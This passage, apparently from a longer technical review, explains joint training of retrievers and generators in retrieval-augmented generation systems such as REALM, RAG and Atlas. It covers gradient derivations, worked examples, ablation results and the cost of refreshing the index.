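$$\nabla_\theta \log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{d} P(d \mid x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log P(y \mid x, d).$$

The generator thus learns mainly from the passages that best explain the answer, and a passage with a posterior near zero hardly affects it.

Guu and colleagues also show that the update matches supervised training with one passage labelled as the positive if that passage makes the right answer certain and every other passage makes it impossible. The posterior is then 1 for that passage and 0 for the rest, and the loss has the same form as DPR's. In less extreme cases the posterior acts as a soft label, whose quality depends on the generator.

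### A worked example

Suppose that the retriever returns three passages for a question:

| Passage | Retrieval probability | Likelihood of the right answer | Product | Posterior | Gradient for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.185 | −0.315 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.667 | +0.367 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.148 | −0.052 |

The products add up to 0.27, the system's probability of giving the right answer. Dividing each product by 0.27 gives the posteriors. Only passage B has a likelihood above 0.27, so its score rises. Passage C's likelihood is twice passage A's but still below 0.27, so its score falls slightly. If passage A were misleading, with a likelihood of 0.01, its gradient would be −0.478. Unlike DPR's loss, this objective therefore penalises a distracting passage more than a harmless one.

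Now suppose that the generator learns to use passage B better, and the answer's likelihood given B rises to 0.8. With the same retrieval probabilities, the total becomes 0.33, B's posterior becomes 0.727 and its gradient rises to +0.427. Improving the generator has strengthened the retriever's training signal, and the retriever will in turn retrieve more passages like B for the generator to learn from. This is the main theoretical reason to train the two together.

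Joint training improves on simpler methods less than it appears to. The gradient depends only on the current probabilities, so the retriever's first update is the same whether or not the generator is frozen. After that, joint training differs from tuning the retriever alone only as the generator changes.

Adding the gradients to the three scores in the example raises B's retrieval probability to 0.44 and the chance of a right answer from 0.27 to 0.34. The generator's improvement alone raises that chance to 0.33, and the two changes together raise it to 0.43. But a developer could also reach 0.43 by making the two changes in independent runs and combining the models. Joint training can beat separate training only through later steps, when the retriever responds to a generator that has already changed. In this example, the generator's change somewhat strengthens an existing preference. The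 benefit would be larger only if the generator's learning changed which passage is best.

REALM includes a real example with the same structure. The word "Fermat" was missing from a sentence explaining that an equilateral triangle is easy to draw with a straightedge and compass because 3 is a Fermat prime. BERT, a language model without retrieval, gave this word a probability of about $10^{-14}$. REALM gave it a probability of 1.0 with a passage that called 257 a Fermat prime, and 0.129 when averaged over its eight candidate passages. If that one passage accounted for the whole average, its retrieval probability was 0.129 and its gradient was +0.871.

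### When the signal is misleading or absent

Mutual reinforcement can also make the retriever increasingly favour a poor passage. Suppose a poor passage has a retrieval probability of 0.7 and a good one 0.3, and an untrained generator gives the right answer a likelihood of 0.3 with either. The retriever gets no gradient, but 70% of the weight in the generator's update falls on the poor passage. The generator may learn an accidental cue from that passage, so that the right answer's likelihood rises to 0.5 with the poor passage and only 0.4 with the good one. The poor passage then has a posterior of 0.745 and a gradient of +0.045, so the next step raises its retrieval probability further.

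Guu and colleagues describe a related problem at the start of training. If the retriever begins with poor vectors, it retrieves passages that have little to do with the text, so the generator learns to ignore them. The retriever then receives no useful gradient and cannot improve. To avoid this, they first trained the retriever on the simpler task of finding the passage that a given sentence came from. They also prevented REALM from retrieving the passage that contained the masked sentence. Because that passage includes the missing word, it would receive a large positive gradient, and the retriever would learn to look for exact copies of its input.

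The retriever gets no training signal when all the retrieved passages give the answer the same likelihood. The average then equals each passage's likelihood, so the posterior equals the retrieval probability and the retriever's gradient is zero. This happens when the generator already knows the answer, or when none of the passages makes any difference to a wrong answer. An example from Lewis and colleagues shows something close to the first case within a single sentence. RAG-Token wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway that named *The Sun Also Rises* and *A Farewell to Arms*, each mentioned in a different passage. The posterior favoured the matching passage at the start of each title and flattened after the title's first token. The generator, BART, could complete the titles from memory, which Lewis and colleagues confirmed by giving it the beginning of the text without any passages.

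This gradient is not quite a measure of utility, because it compares retrieved passages with each other instead of with no passage. If all of them hurt the answer, the least harmful still gains. Guu and colleagues partly correct for this by including an empty passage among REALM's candidates, which can take the credit when retrieval is unnecessary. They also use it to measure utility in terms of probability,

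$$\mathrm{RU}(d \mid x) = \log P(y \mid x, d) - \log P(y \mid x, \varnothing),$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty passage. This value rose steadily during pre-training, and it predicted later accuracy on questions better than the overall likelihood did. Lewis and colleagues tried three ways of adding an empty passage to RAG, and none improved the results. On questions from MS MARCO that were unlikely to benefit from retrieval, their retriever had learned to return a particular set of passages anyway.

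In preliminary experiments on some tasks, including story generation, Lewis and colleagues saw the retriever "collapse" and return the same documents for every prompt. The generator learned to ignore them, and the system did no better than BART alone. Lewis and colleagues suggest this may be because stories depend less on specific facts, or because long outputs give the retriever less informative gradients. A collapsed system would have trouble recovering, because once the generator ignores its passages, the answer is equally likely with each one and the gradient formula gives the retriever no update. They give no figures for the collapse, so it is hard to know how common it was. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* lists it among the causes of instability in joint training.

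Dialogue produces a milder form of the problem, because many replies are acceptable but the training data contain only one. *Hindsight* (Paranjape, Khattab and colleagues, 2021) points out that the generator then has two jobs that tend to conflict. To train the retriever well, it should give the recorded reply a high likelihood only with the passage that the speaker used, but to write well from whatever it receives, it should make use of any passage that suits the conversation.

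Paranjape and colleagues tested a retriever trained on the RAG objective on Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which one speaker draws on Wikipedia. The retriever placed the passage that the speaker had used in its top 10 for 52.8% of turns. For nearly half the turns, a sum over the top 10 would therefore leave out the one passage known to support the reply. They then added a second retriever that takes the reply as input during training and finds passages for the original retriever and the generator to learn from, which raised the figure to 63.9%. On MS MARCO questions, which usually have one right answer, the same change raised it only from 53.2% to 54.4%. The RAG objective therefore seems much better suited to factual questions than to open-ended writing.

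They also report that the retriever and generator learn at different speeds but share a single objective value, so one can start to overfit while the other is still improving. Several later methods keep the objective but change how they estimate which passages helped.

### What joint pre-training changed in REALM

REALM reached 40.4% exact match on Natural Questions, compared with 33.3% for ORQA, its closest predecessor. ORQA trained on a similar objective but had no joint pre-training and used a fixed index. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) reports that later researchers found REALM's fine-tuning insufficient and tried larger batches, more passages per question and human-labelled evidence, among other changes. Newer models trained with the original RAG objective also score higher. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via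 Joint Stochastic Approximation* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 50.5% for one with a 7-billion-parameter generator and a stronger retriever.

Guu and colleagues also ran experiments that changed one part of REALM at a time, and these are more informative than the headline score. In two of them, they reset either the retriever or the generator to its state before joint pre-training, then fine-tuned the system on questions as usual. The results are for the Natural Questions development set. Recall at 5 is the share of questions whose answer appeared in the top five passages before fine-tuning.

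| Version | Exact match (%) | Recall at 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full REALM | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| Generator reset | 37.4 | 38.5 |
| Retriever reset | 35.3 | 13.9 |
| Both reset (ORQA) | 31.3 | 13.9 |
| Random spans hidden | 35.3 | 26.1 |
| Random tokens hidden | 32.3 | 24.2 |
| Index refreshed 30 times less often | 28.7 | 15.1 |

Guu and colleagues conclude that both models benefit and that the best result needs the two together. Their figures also support a less favourable reading of joint training, in which most of the benefit is in the retriever and another generator can use it after fine-tuning. The pre-trained retriever alone added 6.1 points to ORQA, the pre-trained generator alone added 4.0, and the two together added 6.9. Once the better retriever was in place, the generator trained alongside it therefore added only 0.8 points more than one that was not. Both generators had the same architecture,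 so this is only weak evidence about transfer to different models.

The experiment also lacks a control in which REALM's retriever is trained on the same text with a frozen generator, so it cannot separate the effect of joint training from that of training the retriever alone. Resetting the generator afterwards does not replace this control, because the retriever had already learned from a changing generator.

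The results for different choices of hidden words support the point about missing training signals. The full system hides names and dates, such as "United Kingdom" or "July 1969", which usually require outside knowledge. When Guu's team hid random tokens instead, the generator could often fill the gap from the rest of the sentence without using the passages, and recall fell from 38.5% to 24.2%. Choosing examples that need retrieval mattered almost as much to the final score as joint pre-training.

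### Training with a stale index

Pre-training updates REALM's passage encoder at every step, which leaves the index stale. Guu and colleagues tolerated limited staleness and refreshed the index while training continued. One process trained the models on 64 of Google's TPU chips. A second process used a copy of the passage encoder to re-encode the collection on 16 more chips, and it sent back a new index about every 500 training steps.

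REALM uses the old vectors only to choose the candidates. It then re-encodes those few passages with the current encoder and calculates their retrieval probabilities and gradients from the new vectors. A slightly stale index can therefore miss a passage that the current encoder would rank highly, but it does not distort the scores of the passages it finds.

When the index was refreshed 30 times less often, roughly once every 15,000 steps, recall was 15.1%, barely above the 13.9% from before joint pre-training. Exact match was 2.6 points lower than that of ORQA, which had no joint pre-training. A likely reason is that the question encoder kept changing while the search compared its output with vectors from a much older passage encoder. The retrieved passages would then become less relevant, and the generator would learn to ignore them.

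REALM refreshed its index only during pre-training. For fine-tuning on questions, Guu's team built the index once and updated only the query encoder, although they thought further refreshes might help.

### RAG against a frozen retriever and BM25

Lewis and colleagues went further and never updated the passage encoder. RAG's gradient therefore acts on the query vector alone. The change in that vector $q$ follows from the gradients for the scores:

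$$\frac{\partial \log P(y \mid x)}{\partial q} = \sum_{d} \big(P(d \mid x, y) - P(d \mid x)\big)\, E_P(d).$$

In the worked example, the question moves towards passage B and away from A and, slightly, C, while all three stay where they are.

To find out how much this contributed, Lewis's team trained RAG again with the retriever frozen, and once more with BM25 in its place. The generator learned from the right answers in every case. The comparison is therefore between partial joint training and tuning the generator only. These are the results for RAG-Sequence on development questions:

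| Task and measure | BM25 | Frozen DPR | Trained query encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, exact match | 31.8 | 41.2 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 44.1 | 52.1 | 55.8 |
| WebQuestions, exact match | 36.6 | 41.8 | 44.9 |
| CuratedTrec, exact match | 33.8 | 52.6 | 53.4 |
| Jeopardy clues, Q-BLEU-1 | 19.5 | 19.6 | 21.5 |
| MS MARCO, BLEU-1 | 46.9 | 47.3 | 47.5 |
| FEVER, three labels, accuracy | 75.1 | 72.9 | 74.5 |
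| FEVER, two labels, accuracy | 91.6 | 89.4 | 90.6 |

WebQuestions and CuratedTrec are small sets of factual questions. BLEU-1 counts the words an output shares with a reference text, and Q-BLEU-1 gives more weight to names.

Training the query encoder added about 3 to 4 points on the first three tasks. The gains were larger for RAG-Token, at 5.7 points on Natural Questions, 4.7 on TriviaQA and 9.4 on WebQuestions. These are respectable improvements, since DPR had already been trained on questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The 0.8-point gain on CuratedTrec means little because it amounts to one question in a development set of 134. On MS MARCO, the trained and frozen versions of RAG-Token had the same BLEU-1 score, 49.4.

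BM25 beat the trained retriever on FEVER, the fact-checking task. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this is because the claims mostly concern named people and things, which suits word matching. On the three-label version, frozen DPR scored 2.2 points below BM25, and training the query encoder recovered 1.6 of those points. A frozen retriever can therefore be a better choice than a jointly trained one when its method suits the task better.

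These experiments show that updating the query encoder usually beats leaving it frozen. More training on labelled passages might have worked as well, but none of the experiments includes a retriever tuned by other means after DPR's original training.

### Updating the passage encoder in specialised domains

Lewis's team froze the passage encoder to save computation but did not publish a comparison with an updated one. A conference reviewer objected that the reason for freezing it was unclear and needed experimental support. The choice was at least reasonable for the team's tasks, because DPR had been trained on Wikipedia questions and their collection was Wikipedia. A passage encoder that was never trained on medical papers or chat logs is more likely to give useful and useless passages from those sources nearly the same vector.

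Siriwardhana, Weerasekera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Improving the Domain Adaptation of Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Models* with a system called RAG-end2end. It keeps RAG's token-level objective but also updates the passage encoder, and like REALM, it refreshes the index in parallel with training. The collections were much smaller than Wikipedia: 250,000 passages from COVID-19 research papers, 85,000 from news articles and 110,000 from conversations. With four GPUs encoding the largest collection, the system refreshed the index about every 750 training steps.

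Updating the passage encoder during training raised exact match from 3.0% to 8.1% on COVID-19 questions, from 7.3% to 8.4% on news and from 12.1% to 24.3% on conversations. The lower figures are for standard RAG trained on the same questions. Retrieval also improved in all three domains. On conversations, the share of questions with the answer in the top 20 passages rose from 32% to 56%.

The researchers then added a second training task, in which the system retrieves passages for a sentence, such as one from a paper's abstract, and reconstructs the sentence from them. On news, this task helped more than updating the passage encoder. Standard RAG with the task scored 8.6%, slightly above RAG-end2end without it, and RAG-end2end with the task scored 14.1%.

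Siriwardhana and colleagues also made the comparison that REALM and RAG lacked. They tuned DPR on each domain separately with its usual contrastive loss, then started standard RAG training from the result. Training for all the systems below included the reconstruction task, and the figures are exact-match percentages.

| Domain | Standard RAG | Standard RAG from separately tuned DPR | RAG-end2end |
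|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 research | 3.7 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| News | 8.6 | 10.9 | 14.1 |
| Conversations | 14.2 | 15.8 | 26.0 |

RAG-end2end did best in every domain, but its lead over separate tuning varied widely. Separate tuning achieved about four-fifths of RAG-end2end's gain on COVID-19 questions, two-fifths on news and an eighth on conversations.

Differences in training data explain at least part of this pattern. For COVID-19, both methods trained on questions that a language model had generated from the passages. For the other two domains, RAG-end2end trained on questions written by people, while separate DPR training used generated ones. The human questions often came from stretches of text longer than DPR's 100-word passages, and training DPR on them did not help. COVID-19 therefore gives the fairest comparison, and the advantage of joint training there is about one point.

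The other results do show that learning from answers has a practical advantage, because the developer does not have to match each question to a passage. A retriever tuned to a frozen generator would also have this advantage, but Siriwardhana's team did not test one. The absolute scores were also low, so even a large relative gain could leave a system that failed on most questions.

They also report that exact match rose from 28.1% to 40.0% on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. This suggests that updating the passage encoder can help even on familiar kinds of text. But the baseline is labelled "RAG-original", which in the main experiments means a model not trained on the target questions. If it means the same here, some of the 12-point gain came from ordinary fine-tuning.

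Cao and colleagues later separated the contributions of the two encoders more cleanly by training RAG on OR-QuAC, a set of conversational questions with a collection of 68,000 passages. DPR without further training ranked the labelled passage first for 31.2% of questions. Training the query encoder with the generator raised this to 39.0%, and also training the passage encoder, with the index rebuilt every 100 steps, raised it to 47.8%. On this collection, freezing the passage encoder lost about half of the retriever's improvement from training both encoders.

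Rebuilding that index took under two minutes. For a Wikipedia collection of 24 million passages, a rebuild took six hours on four GPUs. Cao's team tried rebuilding the Wikipedia index every 2,000 to 5,000 steps and saw only marginal gains. Rebuilding it every 100 steps would have added 1,200 hours to a single training run.

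## Atlas: joint training against a fixed retriever at two stages

A system can train its retriever and generator together during pre-training on general text, during fine-tuning on a particular task, or during both. In *Atlas*, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) froze the retriever at each stage in turn, which helps show when updating it matters. Like REALM, their system, also called Atlas, pre-trains both models on text with missing words and refreshes the index during pre-training. Unlike REALM's generator, Atlas's can write any text. Its collection is also larger than REALM's, with 37 million passages from Wikipedia, or 387 million when web pages are included.

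The largest version of Atlas, with an 11-billion-parameter generator, scored 42.4% exact match on Natural Questions after training on 64 examples. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and no retrieval, scored 39.6% with 64 examples. With the full training set and a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, close to when the questions were collected, Atlas reached 64.0%. Much of this performance could come from retrieval itself and from a well-trained generator, so the experiments with a frozen retriever are better evidence of how much joint training helps.

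### Why the retriever needs its own loss

Atlas's retriever is Contriever, the ready-made dense retriever from the PopQA experiment. It has 110 million parameters and normally uses the same network to encode queries and passages. Unlike DPR, Contriever was trained on unlabelled text rather than on questions paired with relevant passages.

The generator is T5, an encoder-decoder model, and Atlas gives it 20 passages through a method called Fusion-in-Decoder. The encoder processes the question with one passage at a time, and the decoder then uses all 20 outputs together to write the answer. Encoding the passages separately takes much less computation than encoding one long prompt, because the encoder compares every token in its input with every other. For 20 passages of equal length, a single prompt would need about 20 times as many comparisons.

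Unlike RAG, Fusion-in-Decoder makes one prediction from all the passages without weighting them by retrieval probability, so the answer loss gives the retriever no gradient.

Atlas solves this with two losses. The generator learns to predict the answer from all 20 passages, and the retriever learns from a separate loss that depends on how the generator responds to those passages. This counts as joint training because both models still update in the same run, based on how well the generator predicts the answer. Pre-training uses the same two losses, with the hidden text as the answer. As in REALM, the system is not allowed to retrieve the passage that the hidden text came from.

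### Perplexity distillation

Izacard and colleagues tried four losses for the retriever and settled on one they call perplexity distillation. It first scores each of the $K$ retrieved passages by running the generator with that passage alone and recording the likelihood of the right answer, $P(y \mid x, d_k)$. Dividing each likelihood by their sum gives a target distribution:

$$t_k = \frac{P(y \mid x, d_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(y \mid x, d_j)}.$$

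The retriever has its own distribution over the same passages, computed from its scores $s_k$ and a temperature $\tau$, a setting that controls how strongly the distribution favours the highest scores:

$$r_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of mismatch that is zero when they are identical:

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} t_k \log \frac{t_k}{r_k}.$$

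Training lowers this loss by changing each passage's score in proportion to $(t_k - r_k)/\tau$, so the score rises if the passage's share of the target, $t_k$, is larger than its retrieval probability, $r_k$.

This loss updates only the retriever. The training code treats the target as a constant, so no gradient reaches the generator. Otherwise, the generator could lower the loss by matching its likelihoods to the retriever's current ranking, even if that meant making worse use of a good passage.

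The formula resembles the gradient in REALM and RAG, which is the posterior over passages minus the retrieval probability. The difference is that perplexity distillation computes the posterior as if all the retrieved passages had been equally probable beforehand. For the three passages in the earlier worked example, and with a temperature of 1, the two methods give these results:

| Passage | Retrieval probability | Likelihood of the right answer | Target | Change under perplexity distillation | Change under the RAG objective |
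|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.111 | −0.389 | −0.315 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.667 | +0.367 | +0.367 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.222 | +0.022 | −0.052 |

The match for passage B is a coincidence of these numbers. The methods differ most when the retriever assigns a useful passage a very low probability. Suppose B's retrieval probability is 0.01, with 0.69 for A and 0.30 for C. The RAG objective then gives B a gradient of +0.034, because a passage with a low retrieval probability contributes little to the probability of the answer. Perplexity distillation gives B a gradient of +0.657.

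Perplexity distillation has a drawback when the generator already knows the answer and gives it the same likelihood with every passage. The RAG objective doesn't change the retriever in this case, but perplexity distillation sets the same target for every passage, which pushes the retriever towards scoring them all equally. In the example, A's score would fall by 0.167 and C's would rise by 0.133 for no good reason.

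The target can also have a temperature, and a low one exaggerates small differences. Izacard and colleagues suggest that this may matter for long outputs, whose likelihood may vary little from passage to passage. The default in Facebook Research's *Atlas* code release is 0.01. At that setting, if one passage makes the answer 1% more likely than another does, the formula above would give it about 2.7 times the target probability. This gives the retriever a clearer signal, but a misleading one if the difference is noise.

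### Attention distillation and leave-one-out scoring

EMDR², another of the four losses, is close to the RAG objective but updates only the retriever. The other two keep the form of perplexity distillation but score the passages differently.

Attention distillation scores each passage by how much the decoder attends to it while producing the answer. Izacard and colleagues multiply each token's attention weight by the length of the vector it contributes, since a heavily weighted token with a tiny vector has little effect on the output. They then average these products over the passage. The scores need almost no extra computation because the generator computes attention anyway.

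Leave-one-out scoring removes one passage at a time and measures how much worse the generator predicts the answer from the remaining 19. This is closer to how the generator is normally used, since it reads many passages together. It should also score some passages differently from perplexity distillation. If two passages both state the answer, both score low because removing either one changes little. If each contains half of what a two-step question requires, both score high because removing either one makes the prediction worse, even though neither may look useful alone. The disadvantage is that the generator must run 20 times for each training example, reading 19 passages each time.

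Attention was a poor guide to utility in Zhang and colleagues' measurements, but in Atlas, attention distillation worked about as well as the other losses. Li, Zhang and Zhang (2024) found in *Unveiling the Magic* that whether attention is a useful training signal can depend on the state of the generator. They trained Contriever by attention distillation, with Falcon-1B as the generator and five retrieved passages per question.

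Training both models at once from their original state made the retriever much worse. The share of Natural Questions questions with an answer in the top five passages fell to 3.0%, from 39.1% with the unchanged Contriever. Tuning the generator first with the retriever frozen, and only then training the retriever, raised the share to 64.5%. Exact match was 27.2% for training both at once, 31.8% for tuning only the generator, and 35.2% for training them in sequence. The pattern was the same on TriviaQA.

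In this experiment, training the retriever and generator together was clearly worse than not training the retriever at all. The likely cause is the untuned generator, whose attention had little to do with where the answer was. Li and colleagues did not try simultaneous training from a tuned generator, which might have worked. Atlas also starts from an untuned T5 but does not have this problem, perhaps because its retriever's learning rate in pre-training is a tenth of the generator's, which gives the generator time to learn to use passages before the retriever changes much.

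### Freezing the retriever during pre-training

For their comparisons, Izacard and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter generator and pre-trained each version for 10,000 steps on Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned it on 64 or 1,024 examples from each of three tasks. The figures below are averages of exact match on Natural Questions, accuracy on the fact-checking set FEVER, and word overlap with the recorded reply on the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations.

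| Pre-training | 64 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No joint pre-training | 30.0 | 34.9 |
| Retriever frozen | 42.2 | 51.1 |
| Retriever trained by attention distillation | 43.0 | 51.4 |
| Retriever trained by EMDR² | 43.3 | 49.6 |
| Retriever trained by perplexity distillation | 45.7 | 51.0 |
| Retriever trained by leave-one-out scoring | 43.7 | 50.8 |

The paper describes joint pre-training as crucial for learning from few examples. The model in the first row does score lower than the others, but its generator was also never pre-trained with retrieved passages. With 64 examples, pre-training the generator alongside a frozen retriever adds 12.2 points, and training the retriever by perplexity distillation adds another 3.5. With 1,024 examples, the first step adds 16.2 points and the second adds nothing. Izacard and colleagues also conclude that pre-training mainly affects the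 generator, which learns to use and combine information from the passages.

The scores without retrieval support this. A T5 model pre-trained on the same text but without passages averaged 26.5 with 64 examples and 34.2 with 1,024, so the version in the first row gained little from having passages in its input. On Natural Questions with 1,024 examples, that version scored lower than the model without retrieval, 9.9% against 10.7%. T5 had not been pre-trained with retrieved passages, and a short fine-tuning run was not enough for it to learn to use them. Recent generators such as Llama 3.1-8B use retrieved passages well without any such training, so this pre-training would probably help them less.

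The 3.5-point advantage of joint pre-training with 64 examples is also uncertain. It comes from the best of four losses, which on average beat the frozen retriever by only 1.7 points. Izacard and colleagues saw no systematic difference between the losses and chose perplexity distillation because it was more stable than attention distillation or EMDR² and required less computation than leave-one-out scoring. In their next experiment, which compares pre-training tasks, what appears to be the same configuration scored 42.4 instead of 45.7. A different sample of 64 training examples could explain this. If so, the random choice of examples can change the score about as much as training the retriever does.

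Joint training did help the model predict hidden text during pre-training. The loss was 1.083 without retrieval, 0.823 with a frozen retriever and between 0.766 and 0.783 with a trained one. However, fine-tuning on 1,024 examples made up for the lack of joint pre-training.

The choice of hidden text may have limited what the retriever could learn. Atlas hides random spans averaging three tokens, whereas REALM's retriever learned more from hidden names and dates than from random spans. Izacard and colleagues tested two alternatives, continuing a text from its first half and writing a Wikipedia section from its title, and neither did better than random spans. They did not test hiding names and dates.

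The generator also learned less from poorly matched passages. When the system pre-trained on Wikipedia text but retrieved from web pages, its average score with 64 training examples fell from 42.4 to 39.8, even though every version used Wikipedia for the final tasks.

### Freezing the retriever during fine-tuning

The second experiment starts from the version pre-trained by perplexity distillation and changes only what happens to the retriever during fine-tuning. Updating the whole retriever gave an average of 44.1 with 64 examples and 51.7 with 1,024. Freezing it lowered those averages to 41.1 and 48.3.

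According to the caption of the first experiment, Izacard and colleagues updated the query encoder during fine-tuning, so the "fixed retriever" was probably fixed only in pre-training. This would explain why, with 1,024 examples, a fixed retriever did not lower the score in that experiment but lowered it by 3.4 points in the other.

The scores support the same conclusion. On Natural Questions with 1,024 examples, that model reached 45.3%, while the model whose retriever was jointly pre-trained and then frozen during fine-tuning reached 38.0%. It would be very odd for a retriever that was never updated to beat a jointly pre-trained one by seven points.

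On this reading, the results fit together as follows:

| Retriever in pre-training | Retriever in fine-tuning | Average, 64 examples | Average, 1,024 examples | Natural Questions, 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Query encoder updated | 42.2 | 51.1 | 45.3 |
| Updated | Frozen | 41.1 | 48.3 | 38.0 |
| Updated | Query encoder updated | 45.7 | 51.0 | 44.9 |
| Updated | Fully updated | 44.1 | 51.7 | 47.0 |
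| Frozen | Frozen | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

In the first experiment, the retriever can still adapt to the task later, and training it on general text first helps with few task examples but not with about a thousand. In the second, the retriever has already trained with the generator on general text, and letting it keep adapting to the task helps, especially for question answering. Atlas does not compare joint training throughout with a retriever frozen throughout. The gap would probably be at least as large as in the second experiment, because the frozen retriever would also lack joint pre-training.

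Most of the gain from updating the retriever during fine-tuning is on Natural Questions. With 1,024 examples, full updating added 9.0 points there, but only 0.7 on the conversations and 0.4 on FEVER. Lewis and colleagues found a smaller gain on Natural Questions, between 3 and 6 points, when they trained RAG's query encoder.

The starting retrievers probably account for much of this difference. DPR had already learned from labelled Natural Questions, while Atlas's retriever had trained only on unlabelled text. Its queries during joint pre-training were passages with missing words, which look little like questions such as "who is the bad guy in lord of the rings". In fine-tuning it may have learned mainly what questions look like and which passages tend to answer them, which ordinary contrastive training on labelled passages can also teach.

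Neither experiment includes a retriever tuned in that way, or one tuned to a frozen generator, as in REPLUG, a later method that uses a similar loss. The results therefore favour joint training over a frozen retriever, at least for question answering, but they can't show that it beats tuning the retriever by other means.

A study of proteins shows how much this kind of comparison can depend on the baseline. In *Protriever*, Weitzman, Groth and colleagues (2025) trained an Atlas-style system that retrieves related protein sequences and uses them to predict the effects of mutations. They scored it by the rank correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements from 217 experiments. With a general-purpose protein encoder as the retriever, joint training raised the correlation from 0.432, the score with the encoder frozen, to 0.466. When the retriever had first been trained contrastively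 on known relatives, joint training raised it from 0.440 to 0.479.

Only the joint versions gave the generator extra training, so the gain does not come from the retriever alone. The same type of generator without joint training scored 0.463 with sequences from MMseqs2, a conventional search tool. The best joint system's lead shrinks from 0.039 to 0.016 against that baseline. Contrastive training still helped when joint training followed it, which suggests that relevance labels and generator feedback can complement each other.

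### The cost of refreshing the index

Izacard and colleagues estimate how much computation index refreshes add to full updating by assuming that the computation needed to pass one passage through a network is proportional to the network's number of parameters. Each training step passes $K$ passages through the generator for each of $B$ queries. Training takes about four times as much computation as a single pass, because the system also computes gradients and repeats some calculations to save memory. The computation for one step is therefore $4 \cdot B \cdot K \cdot P_G$, where $P_G$ is the generator's number of parameters.

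Refreshing an index of $N$ passages with a retriever of $P_R$ parameters costs $N \cdot P_R$. If this happens every $R$ steps, the extra cost as a share of training is

$$\frac{N \cdot P_R}{4 \cdot B \cdot K \cdot P_G \cdot R} \approx \frac{N}{100 \cdot B \cdot K \cdot R}.$$

The simpler form applies to the 3-billion-parameter generator, which is roughly 25 times the size of the retriever. With 37 million passages, a batch of 64 queries, 20 passages per query and a refresh every 1,000 steps, it gives

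$$\frac{37{,}000{,}000}{100 \times 64 \times 20 \times 1{,}000} \approx 0.29,$$

or about 30% more computation than with a frozen retriever. This covers only the re-encoding. Perplexity distillation also has to run the generator with each passage separately, and the retriever needs its own updates.

Refreshes add relatively less compute when the generator is larger, because the rest of the training takes more. On the same schedule, the full formula gives an overhead of about 7% for the 11-billion-parameter generator and about 100% for the 770-million-parameter one.

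Refreshing the index is hardest to justify in a short fine-tuning run. Training on 64 examples took 50 steps with a batch size of 32. With 20 passages per query, a single refresh of the Wikipedia index takes nearly 12 times as much compute as the rest of the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the full Natural Questions training set lasted 5,000 steps, so Izacard and colleagues could refresh the index every 500 steps at first and every 2,000 after that.

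### Re-ranking and query-side tuning

One way to refresh the index less often is to retrieve a longer list of $L$ passages from the stale index, re-encode them with the current encoder and keep the best $K$. REALM also re-encodes its candidates, but only as many as it reads. Re-ranking the longer list adds a fraction $L/(100 \cdot K)$ to training compute, or 5% when $L = 100$ and $K = 20$. With this re-ranking, Atlas averaged 44.7 with 64 examples and 51.6 with 1,024, practically the same as with full updating.

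Re-ranking fails if the passages the current encoder would prefer are no longer in the stale index's list. Izacard and colleagues suggest tracking where the chosen passages rank in that list, since more choices from near the bottom would mean the index needs refreshing. They used both methods to pre-train the final models, re-ranking the top 100 passages and refreshing the index every 2,500 steps. *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead finds candidates through an index of the words they contain, then encodes them with the current model.

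Query-side tuning avoids index refreshes. It splits Atlas's shared encoder into two copies, one for passages and one for queries, and, as in RAG, trains only the query encoder. With 64 examples, it scored slightly higher than full updating (45.7 against 44.1), which Izacard and colleagues attribute to less overfitting. The difference is small enough to be chance, but query-side tuning did no worse and needed much less computation.

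With 1,024 examples, full updating was ahead by 0.7 points on average and by 2.1 on Natural Questions. Facebook Research likewise says that query-side tuning works well with few examples but makes the retriever worse with a lot of training data. Izacard and colleagues therefore used query-side tuning for small training sets and updated the whole retriever for large ones.

Newer methods still face the same trade-off. One version of the method in *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) trains only the query encoder, keeping the index and generator fixed, and penalizes it for moving a query's vector far from its starting point. *DEPT* (2026) lets training change the passage encoder but keeps the passage vectors close to the stored ones so that the old index remains usable.

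## EMDR2, JSA-RAG and DRO: three ways to estimate which passages helped

REALM and RAG replace the sum over all passages with a sum over the top k, so a useful passage outside the top k contributes nothing to the training signal.

### Bias and variance

Suppose a collection has only four passages and the retriever returns the three highest-scoring ones. The table compares the gradient with respect to each passage's score under the full sum and under the top-k shortcut.

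| Passage | Retrieval probability | Likelihood of the right answer | Gradient, all four | Gradient, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.1 | −0.206 | −0.126 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.2 | +0.053 | +0.164 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.1 | −0.062 | −0.038 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.9 | +0.215 | None |

Passage D is by far the most useful, and the full sum would raise its score the most. The shortcut leaves out D and gives B about three times the gradient it should get. This estimate is biased, meaning that it is wrong on average. Repeating the step doesn't help, because the retriever returns the same three passages.

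Drawing passages at random removes the bias but makes the gradient estimate vary widely from draw to draw. Suppose each training step draws one passage according to its retrieval probability and weights the update by how likely that passage makes the answer. The gradient for D then averages +0.215, the correct value, but it is about −0.03 or −0.06 in 19 draws out of 20 and about +5 in the other. This high variance makes training slow and unstable.

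### EMDR²: the generator reads 50 passages, the retriever learns from each alone

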